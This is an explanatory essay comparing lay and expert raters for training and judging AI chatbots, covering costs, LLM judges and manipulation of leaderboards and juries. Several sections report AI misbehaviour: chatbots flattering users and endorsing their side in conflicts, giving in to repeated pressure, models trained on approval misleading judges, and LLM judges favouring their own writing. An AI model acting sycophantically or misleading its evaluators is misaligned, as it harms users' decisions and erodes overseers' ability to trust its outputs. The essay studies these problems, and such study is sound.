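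The difference in quality ratings was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and its margin of error suggests that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the endorsing chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other one about 59% of the time. Although this preference is modest, a reward model trained on such choices would learn to give endorsement a reward 0.37 higher, and training would then push the chatbot towards endorsement in every conversation about a conflict.

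These participants were target users talking about their own lives, so they knew far more about the conflict than any paid rater could. But they had an interest in hearing that they were right. Aristotle's guest can judge a feast because flattery plays no part in how the food tastes, but a person who asks for advice about a quarrel may be the worst judge of whether that advice was fair.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so the result doesn't show that people want as much flattery as possible. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one they had instructed to be more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants used the chatbots for decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when that argument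 supported the participant's initial leaning. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot, which participants found less useful and less enjoyable.

The two results fit together if people like some agreement but dislike too much. Training on approval would then increase flattery only until raters started to penalise it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. That level could still be higher than is good for them, especially in a personal conflict, where a mild endorsement may be enough to stop someone apologising.

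In this study, advice from the ordinary chatbot moved participants away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it gave them useful information as well as flattery. The effect was weaker with the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings, so expert opinion about the effects of AI needs checking too.

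### Flattery in current models

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model simulated a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. In one example, the user wanted help with a complaint that accused a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline. Another language model checked whether the tested model had given in to pressure, praised the user too much or treated weak evidence as proof.

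The models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the team built two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that had made a DeepSeek model fail. Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a rater who sees only one question and one answer would miss them.

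Using easier tests, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found sycophancy rates at or near zero in recent models. The tests checked whether a model would accept a false premise or back down under pressure, though they included few examples. Current models seem to have learned to resist obvious traps, but many still give way when a user keeps pushing.

Models show no clear sign of steadily becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no such trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found the most sycophancy in the middle one. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.77, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 3.29, where a score above 4 means severe sycophancy. The paper suggests that smaller models with less preference training may be less prone to flattery. But the models differ in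 many other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of lay ratings.

### What expert approval would do

Expert approval is also only a proxy for quality. Suppose physicians' approval correlates at 0.6 with the number of necessary warnings in an answer and at −0.2 with its clarity to patients. Keeping the physicians' favourite of 16 answers would increase warnings by 1.06 standard deviations and reduce clarity by 0.35. The physicians may not notice the loss of clarity, because they can follow the answer easily.

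Longer answers are the easiest side effect to predict, since clinicians tend to favour more complete ones. HealthBench Professional limits this effect by deducting points for long answers. Gao and colleagues also saw overlong answers in the InstructGPT setting, where the raters were mostly general contractors rather than experts. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to write longer but worse answers from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where many voters know the subject well.

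Hedging is another likely effect, because a vague answer is harder to mark wrong than a definite one. Suppose a physician's rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, deducts 8 for a wrong one and gives 0 for a list of possibilities. Naming the most likely diagnosis scores higher on average than giving a list only if that diagnosis is right more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the time. Below that, training would favour the list. This caution may be what a patient needs when a mistake is dangerous, but it's less helpful to someone who just wants to know whether a rash is probably eczema.

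Instructions to put accuracy first can make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave all eight models such an instruction, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But failures to respond properly to what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini. These changes came from instructions, not from training on expert ratings. Four models also received a prompt asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, which cut their sycophancy by about half or more without making them colder. The team had tuned that prompt to its own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

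The closest evidence from training is a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, who rewarded the same starting models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People judged a sample of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The models also misled judges much less than those trained on the approval-based rewards. But the reward did not encourage good explanations, and the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, with judges often saying they were unsure.

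Expert approval differs from an answer key, however, because experts can miss errors and can also reward a good explanation. Training on expert approval might therefore produce more errors but clearer explanations than training on correctness alone. None of the experiments described here compared otherwise identical models trained on expert ratings and on lay ratings.

Crowdworkers and experts rated the same pairs of answers in the data that Jha reanalysed, so researchers could train one reward model on each group's choices and use them to train two copies of the same chatbot. New experts could then check both chatbots' answers for errors, while target users tried to act on them. The choice of raters changed existing models' win rates only slightly in Jha's analysis, but it could matter much more in training, which would push each chatbot towards whatever its raters overvalued.

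Developers can also use both groups to select answers. Suppose physicians score 16 answers and reject the lowest eight, and lay raters then choose their favourite of the rest. As before, the physicians' scores have a correlation of 0.6 with warnings and, ignoring clarity, are related to lay approval only through warnings. Lay approval of the chosen answer would still be about 1.3 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 when lay raters choose alone. The number of necessary warnings would rise by about 0.24 standard deviations instead of falling by 0.35.

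## What each kind of panel costs and how each can be manipulated

How much more experts cost than lay raters depends on their pay and how long they take. If physicians score 16 answers to every question and lay raters then choose among the best eight, most of the money goes to the physicians.

Popov and colleagues gave professional translators and in-house raters the same scheme for marking errors, and calculated the cost of marking 10,000 translated segments once.

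| | Hours | Total cost | Cost per hour | Cost per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 3,542 | $48,920 | $13.81 | $4.89 |
| In-house raters | 1,625 | $6,500 | $4.00 | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | $75 to $85 | – | less than 1 cent |

Professionals cost 7.5 times as much per segment because they took 2.2 times as long and their hourly rate was 3.5 times as high. These figures exclude recruiting, testing and training the raters, much of which a developer has to repeat for each new language pair.

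Pay is higher in other fields. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five people with advanced degrees an average of $31 an hour to compare AI-written reports on research questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each ranking cost about $25. When the raters also judged relevance, completeness and citations, the task took 90 minutes and cost about $46.

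Writing rubrics takes even longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI to do their own jobs, describes a writer it calls Katya. She found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and her work there was to write questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took several hours, so one could easily cost over $100 before review. A comparison as slow as those in GDPval would cost more than $400 at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported for some lawyers.

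Paying a professional doesn't always buy professional judgment. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the platform Outlier recruited journalists. A freelance journalist in Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* says, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all." He checks AI-generated videos for visual faults and unsuitable content, and for that task he is a lay rater.

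### When cheap ratings stop being a bargain

Extra ratings average out a panel's noise but not its bias. If a panel gives an output n independent ratings, the expected squared error of their average is

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose a lay rating costs $1 and has a bias of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, while an expert rating costs $25 and has a bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. For $25, a developer can average 25 lay ratings, with an expected squared error of 0.5² + 1.5²/25 = 0.34, or buy one expert rating, with an expected squared error of 0.1² + 1² = 1.01.

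| Budget per output | Lay ratings | Error | Expert ratings | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.01 |
| $100 | 100 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.26 |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.035 |

Lay raters are the better buy for budgets below about $95 per output, and experts are the better buy above that. The lay error cannot fall below 0.25, so the last 900 lay ratings barely reduce it. If experts cost only 7.5 times as much as lay raters, as in the translation study, they become the better buy at about $22.

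But calling the lay raters' difference a bias assumes that the experts' standard is the right one. If the developer wants to know how much lay users will like an answer, the lay bias is zero. If both groups' biases ran in the same direction, the experts are now off by 0.4, and their error at $1,000 is 0.16 + 0.025 = 0.185, compared with 0.002 for the lay raters. Lay raters have the lower error at every budget. A developer can use the formula to decide how to spend money only after someone has decided whose standard the ratings should meet.

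Bias also matters less in comparisons. If lay raters score every answer 0.5 points too high, the error cancels when a developer subtracts one model's average from another's. But if they overrate a fluent model by 0.7 points and a plainer one by 0.3, the fluent model gains a 0.4-point advantage that collecting more ratings won't remove.

### Language models as cheap raters

GPT-5.4 could mark more than 500 segments for the price of one marked by a professional translator. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on whose judgment the model reproduces.

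Jha found that LLM judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts. Hwang and colleagues looked for a similar difference between people with more and less specialised knowledge. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored reports on computer science questions. In one round, the human raters were "near-experts" who chose questions in or near their own fields. In another, they were "deep experts" who judged answers to questions they had written on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research. The judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' in 57.3%.

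That difference could easily be due to chance, since it comes from only 60 pairs in one round and 75 in the other. The questions and one of the AI systems also changed between rounds. On relevance alone, the judge agreed more with the deep experts about which paragraphs qualified (54.7% against 43.3%). A follow-up gives the main finding a little more support. When the raters saw the judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, near-experts deferred to the judge more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective. None of the raters were lay people, so the study can't show how closely the judge would match the public.

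The judge agreed with humans more when ranking six systems by their average results (a correlation of 0.40) than when comparing individual reports (0.25). Ignoring ties, this means it put two systems in the same order as the humans 70% of the time, and two reports 62.5% of the time. Two humans comparing the same pair of reports gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, partly because Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when just one of them declared a tie.

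Missing warnings are harder for a judge to catch, as they are for patients. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether three models could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. One set of 540 answers covered pregnancy care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do, and they found significant gaps in 34%.

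The researchers measured how often a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, where guessing gives 50%. On these answers the rate was between 49% and 56%, depending on the model and instructions. On a second set, drawn from HealthBench, the best judge reached 66%. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so sorting them with a judge first would have saved almost no work.

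Even when a judge and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a clinician wanted the answer to warn a pregnant woman against lifting weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge instead marked the answer down for not mentioning conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Training a model with that judge would make it mention pre-eclampsia more often.

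These results don't rule out better judges, because the strongest of the three models, GPT-5 Mini, is well behind current ones. The second data set is also a doubtful standard, because its labels for which answers met the physicians' criteria came from GPT-4.1. However, OpenBioLLM, which was trained further on biomedical text, did no better than the general-purpose Llama 3.3.

Models do much better in translation, where Popov and colleagues found that models could match professionals at finding errors. A translation judge can spot an omission by comparing the translation with the original, while a medical judge has to know what a good answer would have contained.

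The translation judges still depended on human expertise. GPT-5.2 scored 39.3 out of 100 with instructions alone, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided. Adding examples of errors marked by WMT's annotators lowered its average score to 37.0, while adding two examples that several professionals had marked and discussed until they agreed raised it to 44.8. A few good expert ratings can therefore improve thousands of cheap model ratings, but careless examples can make those ratings worse than using no examples.

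Developers who train automated judges on ratings face the same issue on a larger scale. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train a system that would replace them in rating Google's AI answers. Such a system would still reflect those raters' preferences long after they had left.

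### Using a few experts to correct a model

A developer who wants only an average score can combine a cheap judge with a few experts. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers has a variance of 4, and each expert rating adds noise with a variance of 1. Forty expert ratings of randomly chosen answers cost $1,000 at $25 each, and their average has a variance of (4 + 1)/40 = 0.125.

Suppose an LLM judge scores 10,000 answers, including the 40 the experts rated. The developer uses the experts' ratings only to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it from the judge's average score. If the judge's errors vary between answers with a variance of 1, the corrected average has a variance of about (1 + 1)/40 = 0.05. The experts would have to rate 100 answers to match that precision without the judge.

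The method works even if the judge is much too generous, as long as it is fairly consistent. If its errors vary as much as the answers' true quality does, the judge adds nothing. The method also corrects only the average, so it can't show which of the 10,000 answers would harm someone.

### Can models judge research ideas?

Raters can't judge a research proposal by checking for errors like a missing date or a dangerous dose, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the idea was worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

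Getting the experts to agree took a lot of work. Four researchers scored each group of AI-written proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% after it, but the second figure covers only judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's verdicts with those of the other pair, so the improvement wasn't simply due to colleagues persuading each other. Some of it must come from leaving out the less confident judgments, which were probably the harder ones. Some disagreements had a simple cause, such as one person misreading the proposal.

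The final test kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The team estimates that another researcher would agree on 77% of them. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and testing many models makes it more likely that one of them will do so by luck. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

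Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it, while researchers may care more about whether the approach would work.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But with only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so the test can't reliably show which model has the best judgment.

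### Experts who let AI do the rating

A developer can also pay for an expert's judgment and get an LLM's instead. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI in their work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said its contracts forbid the practice and it removes anyone it catches.

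Nobody has published how common this is. An internal document told the people who check raters' work to judge the overall pattern instead of using AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. The checkers look for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of long dashes and very fast work, all of which can also appear in honest raters' work.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst. These two behaviors affect training differently. In the earlier pair of answers, experts choose A 85% of the time and lay raters choose it 40% of the time. Suppose a fifth of the expert ratings aren't genuine.

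| A fifth of the ratings come from | Share choosing A | Score lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, like the rest | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| People choosing at random | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| A chatbot with lay preferences | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Experts who choose the answer they think is worse | 0.71 | 0.90 |

A still wins each time, but training pushes towards it less strongly. Random choices can never make B win on average, however many there are, but a chatbot's preferences can. They are also harder to detect, because two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will usually agree. A developer who drops raters with low agreement will therefore remove the random ones and keep those using the chatbot.

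LLM judges also have known weaknesses. DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found judges favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written themselves. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders deals with the position bias. The bias towards its own writing is more awkward, because a company that uses its own model to judge its own chatbot has an interest in the result, and the judge's bias favours that chatbot.

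### Choosing what the public votes on

Arena doesn't pay its voters, so it can collect far more ratings than an expert panel can. Its ranking helps sell models, so developers have a reason to influence it within the rules.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck moved each one's score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. On Arena's scale, a 20-point advantage raises a model's win rate from 50% to 53%.

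If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the best one is legitimate. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 27 will then score about 45 points above average, and about 36 of those points will reflect better quality. Arena similarly argued in its reply that testing before release helps developers find the version people like best, and that new votes after release correct a lucky score.

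New votes can correct a lucky score, but only if people are voting on the model the company released. Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second at the time. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. Arena changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related test. Arena objected that a language model judged this test, so it wasn't Arena itself. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so both sides had an interest in the dispute. Still, a company that learns from more of the voters' past questions and choices can better please them, whether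 or not its model has become more useful elsewhere.

False votes are a separate risk. Two research teams simulated this kind of cheating in 2025 and found that several hundred to about a thousand votes could move a model up the ranking, because the leading models' scores are close together. If a model has won 2,500 of 5,000 contests, 200 false wins raise its share to 51.9% and its score by about 13 points. If it had won half of 50,000 contests instead, those 200 wins would add only about 1.4 points. One of the teams worked with Arena's developers on defences.

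Both careless and malicious votes can distort a model ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated that if 10% of votes were one or the other, some models could move by up to five places.

### Small juries and large campaigns

An expert panel is easier to check than a crowd because the organisers know who is on it, but its small size gives each member more influence on the average. If one of five experts raises a score by 4 points as a favour, the average rises by 0.8. If one of a thousand voters does the same, it rises by 0.004. Using the median instead protects against one dishonest expert in five, but not against three who cooperate.

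Experts in a narrow field often know one another, and may have trained together or hope to work together. They can favour each other's work without explicitly agreeing to. A developer can hide names, but a specialist may recognise a colleague's style.

The Eurovision Song Contest has had trouble with both experts and the public. In 2022, each country's jury had five music professionals. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which organises the contest, found irregular votes in the second semi-final from six juries, those of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino. Four of these juries gave their top five places to the other five countries, and the remaining two came close.

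A jury that picked five of the 17 other countries at random would choose a given set of five about once in 6,200 tries. But juries don't choose at random, and neighbours may share musical tastes, so the stronger evidence was that the 15 other juries' combined ranking put five of the six countries outside the top eight. The EBU threw out the six juries' votes and replaced them with estimates based on countries that had voted similarly in the past. Some of the broadcasters disputed its account.

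From 2023, the EBU let the public alone decide the semi-finals. The public vote itself came into dispute after the 2025 final, in which Israel won it with 297 points but received only 60 from the juries and finished second to Austria. The EBU's own fact-checking network reported that an Israeli government agency had paid for advertisements urging people to vote for Israel up to 20 times, the maximum allowed. Several broadcasters asked for a review. The rules at the time allowed the advertising, and nobody can tell from the totals how many votes it produced and how many came from people who liked the song or wanted to support Israel anyway.

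Repeat voting gives a committed minority great influence even without advertising. Suppose 3% of voters each cast 20 votes for one song, and everyone else casts one vote for a different song. The first song gets 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.97) = 38% of all votes. With a limit of ten votes per person it gets 24%, and with a limit of one it gets 3%.

For 2026 the EBU cut the limit from 20 to 10 and brought juries back to the semi-finals. It also enlarged each jury from five people to seven, at least two of them aged 18 to 25, and required jurors to promise to vote independently. New rules discouraged large campaigns by outside parties, including governments.

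One juror's favouritism counts for less on a jury of seven, and when juries and the public both vote, anyone who wants to fix the result has to influence both. But comparing the two groups can reveal manipulation only if their scores are kept separate. In 2022, the EBU could tell that the six Eurovision juries' votes were odd because it had 15 other juries to compare them with. A developer who pools expert and lay ratings before looking at them can't make that comparison, and may never learn which group was influenced.
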